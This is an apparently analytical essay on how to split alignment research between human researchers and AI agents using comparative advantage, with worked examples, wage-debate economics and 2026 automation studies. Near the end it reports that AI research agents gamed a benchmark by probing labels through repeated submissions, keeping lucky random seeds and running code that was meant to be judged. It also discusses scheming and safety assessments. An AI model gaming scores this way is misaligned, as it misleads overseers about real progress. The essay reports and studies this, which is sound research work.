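# Dividing Alignment Research Between People and AI by Comparative Advantage

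## Alignment research and the question of who should do it

AI alignment research is the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want. "Alignment" refers to what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it or whether the aim is good. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) notes that an aligned system could be too stupid to do what it was asked, or could run a huge phishing attack just as a human scammer wished. The field is small. By the article's estimate, about 100 people worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025. Most AI research still goes into making systems faster, cheaper and more capable.

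### What the work consists of

Sycophancy is one familiar fault of chatbots. Before researchers can work on it, somebody has to decide that it deserves their time more than many other faults do, and then define it exactly. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, a definition that excludes plain flattery.

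Next comes the measure. For each fault they study, Chen and colleagues use three to five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. On each benchmark they work out how much of the possible improvement a new training method achieves:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the model's score before the new training, and 1 is a perfect score. A model that starts at 0.6 and rises to 0.8 has closed half the gap. They then take the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so that a method scores zero overall if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved. They disqualify methods that damage the model's general abilities, and they hold back one further benchmark to test whether the improvement carries over to questions nobody optimised for. Somebody has to make all of these choices before the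 first experiment runs.

The experiments are mostly engineering: writing training code, building data, running jobs and finding out why they failed. A researcher then has to interpret the result. A better score might mean that the model now sticks to the truth, or only that it has learned something specific to the test.

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, sorts this work into two buckets. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview, he told Filan that one bucket holds ordinary machine-learning work, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results. The other holds the questions of what to run and where to go after finishing a paper. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike says that decisions calling for taste take up only a very small fraction of his field's time. But in the interview he called the second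 bucket "highly leveraged", because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising.

Alignment research has to end in a judgement about whether a particular system is safe to use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, call this judgement an overall safety assessment in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They are concerned with scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they define the assessment as an estimate of how probable it is that the next AI agent is not scheming. It may be a long report, a structured argument or one person's opinion. Researchers cannot directly measure whether an agent is scheming, because that would mean releasing it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see what happens. They rely instead on indirect evidence from tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal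 workings and experiments on weaker models, and then have to decide what that evidence shows about the real system.

### Four kinds of task

These jobs differ in how anyone can tell whether they have been a success, and researchers have names for the differences.

An *outcome-gradable* task is one whose result a fixed measure can score, without an expert judging each answer. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term, using the example of weak-to-strong supervision. In that task, the researcher trains a strong model using only the guidance of a weaker one, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The score, called "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Reducing sycophancy is also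 outcome-gradable, once someone has chosen the benchmarks.

A *fuzzy* task lacks clear criteria for a good answer, and competent people may disagree about it. In red teaming, where testers try to provoke a model into bad behaviour, somebody has to read the transcript and say what happened. One reader may think the model tried to deceive, while another thinks it was confused. Some tasks that look precise also contain fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an AI agent doing "automated red teaming" has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situation to build and how to present its findings.

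People can judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though nobody can write down a complete rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term *hard-to-supervise* for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Using many reviewers tends to cancel out scattered mistakes, but not a bias the reviewers share. Their main alignment example is combining evidence into an overall safety assessment. Suppose that ten papers each give some evidence that a new agent is not scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But if all ten rest on the same wrong theory of how such agents behave, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, and a reviewer could check them one at a time without finding a mistake.

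The evidence that alignment has many tasks of this kind is mostly historical. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 forced them to drop it. That delay did little harm, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The analogy seems reasonable to me, but it doesn't show how often reviewers of alignment research go wrong. Bowkis and colleagues list better measurement among the work still to do.

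*Conceptual research* is research that people can evaluate mainly by thinking about it, because neither experiment nor formal proof will settle it in time. This definition, from Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), depends on how people check the work, regardless of the skill it required. One example from alignment is a 2019 analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of the risk that training produces a model with goals of its own. Einstein's relativity does not count, though it was a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. A topic can also stop being conceptual research, and Carlsmith notes that more capable models have let researchers test some ideas about deceptive AI that they could once only argue about.

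Conceptual tasks are often hard to supervise. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual work, and cites the persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism. But a lack of tests is a different problem from biased judgement, and a safety assessment can rest on hundreds of experiments and still be hard to supervise. Much of alignment research is neither conceptual nor gradable by a single number. Carlsmith compares it to normal science, in which researchers argue over what an experiment means and then run another one. His examples include the finding that language models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways.

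### The plan to have AI do it

In 2022 Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that people could aim for a "minimal viable product" instead of solving the whole alignment problem themselves. The software industry uses this term for the simplest version of a product that is of real use. For alignment, it would be an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. Leike argued that this system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try more things in parallel, and because judging an idea is often easier than having it. Carlsmith uses the term for AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He adds that people could still supervise and evaluate such an AI's work.

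A year later Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, started a team to build such a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team's goal of "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team gave itself four years. Leike told Filan that he expected AI to take over one type of task at a time, rather than replace one employee at a time, while people concentrated on whatever AI was not yet doing. The team collapsed well before the four years were up, but both OpenAI and Anthropic kept the plan.

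*Alignment is not solved* reports that by January 2026 Claude was writing almost all the research code, running standard jobs mostly by itself and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll a couple of months earlier, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. In experiments that year by Wen and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, automated alignment researchers (AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments with little or no human direction) outscored human researchers on problems whose outcomes can be graded.

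OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants a full automated researcher by March 2028, and expects that such a system could also work on alignment. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. OpenAI expects progress to increase by less than the amount of work, because other bottlenecks remain. People at the company still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

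The usual reason for automating alignment research is that human researchers are few and slow. Wen and colleagues have more promising directions than researchers to follow them, so every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is an hour not spent on vaguer, riskier ones. Hiring helps only gradually, whereas Leike told Filan that a company can get more automated researchers just by buying more GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Carlsmith is more worried about speed, because he expects that once AI is accelerating its own development, safety work that only people can do will fall behind unless very little of it is needed or developers hold back. Anthropic gave a similar reason in August 2026, saying that automation lets safety research keep pace "as AI begins to build itself".

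A shortage of people is a reason to want AI's help, but it doesn't show that the help is any good or settle which tasks AI should take. Bowkis and colleagues fear that even agents that aren't trying to sabotage anything could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments. The researchers Transformer interviewed knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do alignment research on its own.

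### If AI becomes better at everything

In the last step of the plan Bowkis and colleagues sketch, people hand over the main responsibility for research once agents outperform them at all the relevant tasks. But a restaurant owner who cooks better than her chef and keeps the books better than her bookkeeper still has to decide who does what each night. Alignment researchers may soon be in the position of the chef and the bookkeeper. If AI becomes better than they are at every part of the work, should they still do some of it, and which parts?

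People who say "yes, this part" may mean different things. They may mean that people produce more or better work per hour on the task, which economists call an absolute advantage. A trial can settle whether this is true of current models, but the answer could change with the next one. The remark by Wen and colleagues that vague, risky bets "most need human judgment" is easy to read this way.

They may instead mean that people are *less bad* at it. If AI were fifty times as productive as people at writing code but only slightly better at choosing problems, people would be worse at both tasks. They could still have a comparative advantage in choosing problems, meaning that they would give up less other work by doing it than AI would. A claim of comparative advantage always involves at least two tasks, so testing only one cannot confirm or refute it.

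Or they may mean that people *should* do the task, regardless of who is better at it. Leike told Filan that humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even long after they stop understanding everything AI does. He almost certainly did not mean that they would do the job faster. OpenAI likewise ties the decision about whether to proceed with self-improving AI to human control and "informed democratic choices", which are not matters of skill.

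The same proposal can rest on any of these grounds. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for methods that do well on them, and people refine what it finds. One defender of the human share might say that people build better benchmarks, which a side-by-side trial would test. Another might concede that AI would win the trial but argue that people would be even less useful elsewhere, which is a claim about all the other tasks as well. A third might hold that people ought to decide what counts as good behaviour in a machine, regardless of how the trial turned out.

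## Calculating who should do what

Even an AI that is better than people at every part of alignment research cannot spend the same hour on two tasks. Deciding who should do what therefore requires working out what each side gives up by doing a task. The English economist David Ricardo gave the standard example in 1817, with two countries and two goods.

### Cloth and wine

In the chapter *On Foreign Trade* (Econlib's edition), Ricardo supposed that England needs 100 workers for a year to make a certain amount of cloth and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs 90 for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal is better at both, but Ricardo argued that it should make wine and buy its cloth from England.

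To make another batch of wine, England has to take 120 workers away from cloth, where they would have made 1.2 batches. Portugal has to take away only 80, who would have made 0.89 of a batch. Portugal therefore gives up less cloth per batch of wine than England does. The inverse ratios give the wine lost per batch of cloth, which is 0.83 of a batch in England and 1.125 in Portugal, so England gives up less wine. Because the ratios for two tasks are always inverses, nobody can be at a comparative disadvantage in both.

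Suppose each country starts by making one batch of each good, which takes 220 workers in England and 170 in Portugal. If all the English workers switch to cloth, they make 2.2 batches. If all the Portuguese switch to wine, they make 2.125. Both totals are higher than the original two batches, although nobody is working longer or has become more skilled.

A footnote in the same chapter describes a case closer to that of a research team. One man is 20% better than another at making hats and 33% better at making shoes. Ricardo thought both would gain if the better man made only shoes and the other made only hats.

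### Ten hours each

Suppose that in an hour a person can either run one experiment or judge what one experiment means, while an AI can either run 20 experiments or make two judgements, each as good as the person's. A finding needs one experiment and one judgement. The person and the AI each have ten hours. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

If they work apart, the person spends five hours running experiments and five judging them, and produces 5 findings. The AI takes 0.05 hours to run an experiment and 0.5 hours to judge it, or 0.55 hours per finding, so it produces 18.2 findings in ten hours. Their total is 23.2 findings.

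If the person only judges, they make ten judgements. The AI can then spend about 1.4 hours running 27.3 experiments and the other 8.6 hours making 17.3 judgements. Together they produce 27.3 findings, 18% more than they did working separately.

If the person did only experiments, the total would fall to 19.1 findings, fewer than if the two had worked separately. The AI alone would produce 18.2, so the person's ten hours add 9.1 findings when spent on judging but only 0.9 when spent on experiments. Each judgement the person makes saves the AI half an hour, while each experiment saves it three minutes.

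The same reasoning gives a formula for the total:

$$\text{findings} = \frac{\text{AI-hours} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{human hours}}{0.55}$$

It holds whenever people only judge and the AI has time to run all the experiments and do some of the judging. A person judges as much in an hour as the AI does in half an hour.

### The rule for a longer list

Let $h_i$ be how much of task $i$ a person gets done in an hour, and $a_i$ how much an AI gets done. Let $V_H$ be the value of a human hour in its best use, and $V_A$ the value of an AI-hour in its best use. People should take task $i$ when

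$$\frac{h_i}{a_i} > \frac{V_H}{V_A}$$

and AI should take it when the ratio on the left is smaller. If the two ratios are equal, either can do it.

To see why, let $p_i$ be the value of one unit of task $i$. A human hour on the task produces $p_i h_i$ and uses up an hour worth $V_H$, so each dollar of human time returns $p_i h_i / V_H$. Each dollar of AI time returns $p_i a_i / V_A$. The task should go to whichever side gives the higher return, and $p_i$ cancels when the two are compared. A task's importance is therefore not in itself a reason to give it to people. A lab may care far more about a safety assessment than about a plotting script, but this raises the value of human and AI work on the assessment by the same factor.

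Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson (1977), in *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model with a Continuum*, applied this rule to a range of goods. They ranked the goods by how much labour one country needs to make each, relative to the other country, and divided the list at the ratio of the two countries' wages. One country makes the goods above that point and the other makes the rest.

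The table does the same for a research project with five tasks, again using invented hours. The team has 100 human-hours, and the last three columns show who should do each task if it also has 10, 100 or 1,000 AI-hours.

| Task | Human hours needed | AI-hours needed | Person's output relative to AI's | 10 AI-hours | 100 AI-hours | 1,000 AI-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | people | people | both |
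| Judging the results | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | people | people | AI |
| Building the benchmark | 20 | 6 | 0.3 | people | AI | AI |
| Reading transcripts | 40 | 4 | 0.1 | both | AI | AI |
| Running experiments | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | AI | AI | AI |
| *Projects finished* | | | | 1.6 | 6.7 | 45 |
| *Value of a human hour, in AI-hours* | | | | 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.8 |

AI is better at every task on this list, and its skills are the same in all three columns. Only the amount of AI labour changes, and this moves people off building benchmarks and then off judging results. The order of the list stays the same. A team can use the order to decide which task people should give up next, but it also needs to know how many hours people and AI each have to decide how many tasks people should keep.

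For Dornbusch and colleagues, too, the cut depends on the size of the two workforces. They assume that people everywhere spend a fixed share of their income on each good. If $L$ is the number of workers at home, $L^*$ the number abroad, and $\theta$ the share of world spending that goes to goods made at home, then wages at home relative to wages abroad must be

$$\omega = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \cdot \frac{L^*}{L}$$

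for home workers to earn exactly what the world spends on their goods. The cut falls where this relative wage equals the productivity ratio of the last good on the home country's list. If the foreign workforce grows, the home country makes fewer kinds of goods, but its relative wage rises, though by proportionally less than its relative size has shrunk. Research projects need fairly fixed amounts of each task instead of fixed shares of spending, but the table shows a similar pattern.

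Sorting tasks is pointless if all the ratios are the same. When two countries need identical amounts of labour for every good, Dornbusch and colleagues call specialisation "indeterminate and inessential". Likewise, if an AI were exactly ten times as fast as a person at every task, any division of the work would produce the same total.

The rule also treats tasks as separate, but some are not. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), it can be cheaper to let AI do a step where people have the advantage if AI already does the steps on either side.

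### A thousand AI-hours

If the AI in the two-task example had 1,000 hours and people still had ten, the AI alone would produce 1,818 findings. People should still judge, for the same reason as before, and they would still add 9.1 findings, for a total of 1,827.

The AI side now spends about 909 hours judging, although people have the comparative advantage in it, because ten human judgements are far too few. Alan Deardorff's summary of Ricardo's model lists two standard outcomes: either each country makes only one good and both gain from trade, or one country makes both goods and that country neither gains nor loses. The research example is the second case, since the AI side does both jobs. The whole gain from cooperating therefore comes from the better use of human time, which yields 9.1 findings instead of 5.

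A human hour is still worth half an AI-hour. Suppose that an AI-hour costs $4 and a researcher's hour costs $150 (the next section gives the source for these figures). The human hour then does $2 worth of work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives a higher cost for the weak-to-strong experiments of Wen and colleagues, about $18,000 for 800 hours of AI research, or $22 an hour. At that price the human hour is worth $11. This is probably too high, because part of the $22 paid for training models, which a person running the same experiments would also have had to do.

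Comparative advantage therefore tells a manager that people should judge. It does not say that hiring someone to judge is worth the money.

### Hours already paid for and hours still to buy

If a lab will pay a researcher's salary whatever happens, the salary shouldn't affect how the researcher spends their time. An hour of judging adds 0.9 of a finding and an hour of running experiments adds 0.09, so the researcher should judge, even though each hour costs $150 and $2 of AI time would do the same work.

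A lab deciding how to spend its next $150 is in a different position. The money could buy one human hour and 0.9 of a finding, or 37.5 AI-hours and 68 findings. The test for buying human time looks much like the assignment rule, but with prices in place of values. A new hire is worth the money if there is some task $i$ that the lab needs done for which

$$\frac{h_i}{a_i} > \frac{\text{price of a human hour}}{\text{price of an AI-hour}}$$

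If the person costs $150 an hour and the AI costs $4, the person would have to do as much of that task in an hour as the AI does in 37.5 hours to match it on cost. If the AI costs $22 an hour, the person would have to do as much in an hour as the AI does in about 7. In the example, the person does as much in an hour as the AI does in half an hour.

Ricardo saw that his result depended on capital and labour staying in their own countries. If English capital and labour could move to Portugal, he wrote, consumers in both countries would be better off having all the wine and cloth made there. He thought this would not happen, because people with property disliked leaving home or trusting their money to a foreign government. A lab, by contrast, can often move money from salaries to computing power, and when it can, comparative advantage no longer guarantees the weaker producer a share of the work.

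But the comparison of 68 findings with 0.9 assumes that the lab can buy as many AI-hours as it likes at $4. Suppose instead that its computing power is fixed. Each AI-hour is then worth the 1.8 findings it produces. If the lab would pay $1,000 for a finding, an AI-hour is worth about $1,800 to it and a human hour about $900, so hiring people at $150 an hour is a bargain.

The comparison also assumes that AI can do every task, even if only slowly. If AI could run experiments but not judge them, ten human hours would produce at most ten findings, even with 1,000 AI-hours. An eleventh human hour would add another finding and require only 20 cents' worth of AI time. The long debate over how advanced AI would affect wages is largely about these two assumptions, applied to the whole economy.

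### The dispute over wages

Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepted that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but argued that most people could still have well-paid work. His example was a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because his own time is limited and better spent on deals. There can be many copies of an AI, but each needs computing power, and the world has only so much at any given moment. Smith argued that people will have work as long as AI is short of something people don't run on, such as computing power.

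In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power could provide either a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The doctor should still see the patient, despite being five times worse at it, because using the computing power for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering. The choice depends on the $2,000 the computing power could earn elsewhere, however little it cost to produce. A lab with a fixed allowance of computing power faces the same choice.

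Several readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He answered that more AI makes a society richer, and a richer society finds more for AI to do, so the opportunity cost of using AI on minor tasks keeps rising. But he allowed that people could lose. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but engines still replaced them because the city land and human care they needed had more profitable uses. If AI and people both need energy, the owners of AI could bid up its price until people cannot afford food. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he complained that readers had mistaken a claim about what was possible for a prediction, and he called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

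In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024, Steve Newman pressed Smith on this point. He asked why a planetary overlord who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping inefficient human workers alive, when the same land, materials and electricity could go into chip factories, and so into more AI. Computing power may be scarce this year, but over a longer period the overlord can choose how much to build. Smith replied that it depends on the technology, since there may be limits on how fast anyone can turn energy into computing power. He cited the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Newman did not see why that would stop the world from building more factories.

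Smith and Newman eventually agreed on most points. Comparative advantage would keep people in work if nature or the law limited how much society could put into AI. Without such a limit, people would need to get a share of the wealth by some means other than work. Smith added that the problem arises only if AI replaces the full range of human skills. Newman did not expect nature to impose any serious limit.

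Newman also thought the argument rested on several hidden assumptions. People's work may be worse as well as slower, employing them brings overheads, and they need time to adapt when their tasks change. Smith shared the worry about speed. He wrote that if AI took over medicine for ten years and then moved on to something more valuable, the medical schools would have withered in the meantime.

In 2025 Matthew Barnett argued in an article for Epoch AI, a research institute, that AI could push wages below what a person needs to survive. The article modelled AI workers as simply more workers. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, identifies the model as the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula for an economy's output. With technology $A$, capital $K$, labour $L$ and a fixed capital share $\alpha$, output and the wage are

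$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}, \qquad w = (1-\alpha)\, A \left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ counts people and AIs together. If capital's share is a third, and AI makes the workforce a hundred times as large before the stock of tools and buildings can grow, the wage falls to about a fifth of what it was. Growth in capital could eventually restore the wage. But if land or some other resource is fixed, each worker has less of it, and wages may stay low. Barnett granted that faster innovation could more than make up for this, but doubted that innovation could continue forever.

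Comparative advantage cannot help anyone in this model, because AIs and people differ by the same factor at every task. Tabarrok thinks this assumption is the model's mistake. It implies that an AI that could do the work of ten software engineers could also do the work of exactly ten mechanics or exactly ten piano teachers. He argues that engines were about a hundred times better than horses at all of a horse's jobs, but that AI's lead over people varies enormously from task to task. When the lead varies, more AI always raises the physical amount that a person can produce.

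The two-task example partly supports Tabarrok. An hour of human work yields half a finding without AI and 0.9 of a finding when AI runs the experiments. But the yield never rises above 0.9, and at $4 an hour AI can produce a finding for $2.20. Tabarrok says that the price of what people make could fall by more than their output rises, and he relies on new technology and new demand to keep wages up. *On comparative advantage and AGI* states that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. A 2026 essay, *Why I'm worried about job loss*, adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

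In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) still expect wages to collapse, but they also expect most people to be much better off, because investments and government payments will support them. The essay appeared on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible. Whether or not they are right about incomes, they have given up Smith's claim that wages will support people.

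Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the most useful model for a research team. Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that the amount of computing power keeps growing. The amount of work of type $\omega$ that gets done is

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L(\omega)$ is human labour, $Q(\omega)$ is the computing power spent on it, and $\alpha(\omega)$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price soars. Restrepo's examples include energy, science and decision-making. Other work, such as crafts and hospitality, is supplementary.

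AI eventually does some of all the bottleneck work. This looks like a breach of Ricardo's principle, but it is what happened with 1,000 AI-hours. If AI stuck to some bottleneck tasks and people to the others, AI's part would keep growing while the human part stood still, and the growth would be wasted. From then on, people should do whatever saves the most computing power, and their wage is the value of what they save. When all work is a bottleneck, total output is

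$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s \mathrm{CEU}(s)\, H(s)\right)$$

$H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$. $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$ is the most computing power needed to replace one of them at any task. $A$ is now the output from a unit of computing power. The formula for findings has the same form, with AI-hours in place of $Q$, 1/2 in place of $\mathrm{CEU}$, and 1/0.55 in place of $A$.

The model partly supports both Smith and Barnett. Wages do not fall to zero, and if computing power and human skill are the only scarce things, total wages end up higher than they were before AI. If they ended up lower, a group of people could do better by setting up a zone without AI and working as they used to. In the research example, people contribute 9.1 findings, up from 5. But labour's share of income falls toward zero as computing power grows. People account for a third of the findings with ten AI-hours and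 half a percent with 1,000.

In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a constant, and so do wages, which does not support Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit. Smith's claim has more support in the version where AI also does science. Technology there multiplies the output of every human and machine worker, so the equation implies that wages keep rising even as labour's share vanishes. Restrepo also concedes that the argument about the AI-free zone fails if people and AI compete for some other finite resource, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Newman raised the same issue, which no model can settle because it depends on how scarce such resources turn out to be.

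The evidence that computing power will stay scarce is weak. A May 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, points out that chips are approaching atomic limits, which leave room for only about 140 times more density. But it also reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. Chips did not become 280 times denser in those two years, so most of the saving must have come from elsewhere, and a limit on density doesn't show that costs will stop falling. The article's better argument is that people find new uses for AI as it gets cheaper, which keeps computing power in demand.

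### Salaries or computing power

A research team doesn't set wages for the whole economy, so a researcher whose hour is worth $2 to one lab may easily earn $150 at another that still has work AI cannot do. But the team resembles Newman's overlord, because salaries and computing power both come out of its budget. Smith's argument holds only if AI is limited by something that people don't use up. If a lab can spend each dollar on either salaries or computing power, people and AI compete for money, as they do for energy in Newman's example, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that any of the money should go to people.

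Some companies already make this trade. 404 Media's *Startups Brag They Spend More Money on AI Than Human Employees* quotes the head of Swan AI, a four-person startup, who was proud of a $113,000 AI bill for one month. That is about $28,000 per person, more than a month's pay for a full-time researcher at $150 an hour. To know whether the money was well spent, Swan AI would have to compare what the last $28,000 of AI time produced with what a fifth person would have added.

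Budgets are often less flexible than this. Cloud credits cannot be used to pay salaries, and a team inside a large company may get a fixed share of the computing power, as OpenAI's Superalignment team was promised. When it considers hiring, such a team should ignore the $4 price and estimate what the next AI-hour would produce and how many AI-hours a new colleague would free. If good experiments are waiting for computing power, a person who frees half an AI-hour every hour may well be worth $150 an hour.

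Time can matter as much as price. *There should be USD100M grants to automate AI safety* argues that if powerful AI is only a few years away, safety funders should spend far more than they do now. It supports higher salaries and faster hiring, but argues that these probably can't absorb enough money in time, so it recommends large grants for automated labour. This argument holds even if AI is no cheaper per finding than people, as long as a funder can buy more AI labour sooner.

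The case for hiring is strongest when AI cannot do some task at all. Suppose that only people can choose the questions for the team in the table, which has 100 human hours and 1,000 AI-hours. They have time to choose 20, so the team finishes 20 projects instead of 45 and leaves 600 AI-hours unused. Each additional project would take $750 for five more human hours and $80 worth of AI time. If a project is worth more than that, the team should keep hiring until it has 250 human hours, which is enough to keep the AI busy on 50 projects. After that, extra human hours add much less unless the team also buys more AI time. Without more AI time, one more project would take about 45 human hours: five to choose the question, and 40 to judge results, which frees the 20 AI-hours that the other tasks need.

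A team deciding whether to hire should therefore look for tasks on which AI's output is close to zero before measuring how far ahead AI is on the rest. It should count people's checking of AI's work among these tasks, because checking may limit the number of projects if nobody can rely on a finding until a person has checked it.

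## Measuring how well people and AI do each task

To apply the assignment rule, a team needs to know how much a person and an AI each get done in an hour, for every task on its list. The most direct way to find out is to set a standard and time both sides. If a person takes $T_H$ hours to meet the standard and an AI takes $T_A$, then

$$\frac{h_i}{a_i} = \frac{T_A}{T_H}$$

A task that takes a person ten hours and an AI two hours has an AI-to-human time ratio of 0.2. Published experiments rarely record both times, and some kinds of alignment work seem to have no figure for either people or AI.

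### A list of tasks

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, the alignment researcher David Africa (2026) sorted alignment research into four categories to help his team decide whom to hire and what to fund. He based the categories on five factors in how quickly AI takes over a task: how easily someone can check the result, how well specified the task is, how fast feedback arrives, how much training data exists and how many fields the task combines.

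*Specified technical execution* means following instructions, such as running a known benchmark on a new model or implementing a published protocol. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months, with well-defined mathematics perhaps taking 6 to 12 months longer.

*Open-ended technical work* has a clear subject but no set procedure. Examples are working out what a feature inside a model represents, or designing a new test for sycophancy. In Africa's middle forecast, the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, a team could hand over open-ended experimental work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle.

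*Formalization* is Africa's term for making vague concerns precise. Many people worry about "deceptive alignment", but somebody has to define it exactly enough to write a test, and then be confident that the test detects the right thing. In three of the five research agendas his team follows, researchers had not yet found the right precise questions. He expected AI to roughly double people's productivity at this task by suggesting definitions for them to evaluate, and he expected no larger gain for 18 months.

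*Strategic judgement* covers deciding which research directions are worth pursuing and weighing all the evidence on how far to trust a model. Africa suspected that this would be the last task AI took over.

He concluded that his team should concentrate on making concerns precise and on strategic judgement, and build tools to hand off execution. "That seems to be our comparative advantage," he wrote. Outside the team, he would fund open-ended work and formalization, but not execution.

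Africa's evidence got thinner as he went down the list. He could cite many benchmarks for execution. He described the quantitative evidence for formalization as "Thin!" and asked readers to tell him of any good benchmarks. For strategic judgement, he relied mostly on the fact that nobody had claimed to automate it. One person he had heard from thought people's opinions might be no better than AI's by the end of 2026, but Africa considered this highly speculative.

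His estimate that AI doubles productivity also doesn't measure how much AI would get done alone, which we need to know to apply the rule. It compares a person who has AI with a person who doesn't.

### Nine agents and two researchers

The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues belongs to open-ended technical work, with the great convenience of a score. They trained a small model to judge which of two chatbot replies was better, then had to use its often mistaken judgements to train a model eight times as large. The score, performance gap recovered, is

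$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

This measure works like the closed fraction in the sycophancy example, except that the baseline is the weak teacher's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy the larger student model reaches when it trains on correct answers.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in all, and scored 0.97, about four times as high, at a cost of about $18,000. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, their 112 hours would cost $16,800 at $150 an hour, about the same as the agents' work.

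The agents' score of 0.97 against the people's 0.23 doesn't mean that an agent is four times as productive. The people were only tuning known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and build on the people's code. The score also isn't proportional to the amount of research done, because one good idea might close most of the gap at once. To measure relative productivity, Wen and colleagues would have had to time how long each side took to get from the same starting point to the same score.

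The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, so some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. Some trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by chance. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On programming problems, where the task was to predict whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but any trick they missed would have counted as output.

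Anthropic reported results from testing the agents' two best methods on new subjects. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice what the people's methods achieved. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming.

Wen and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to test a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that they had set it up badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgements. One failed trial can't show that the agents' other methods would fail, but it does show how much the comparison between agents and people depends on the standard used. The agents' work was far better than the people's on small models, but it had yet to produce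 a detectable gain on Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic had also picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended work with no single measure of success.

### Thirty ideas and a long search

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with more people on more problems. The study's original title included the word "reliably". Chen and colleagues have since removed it and limited the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

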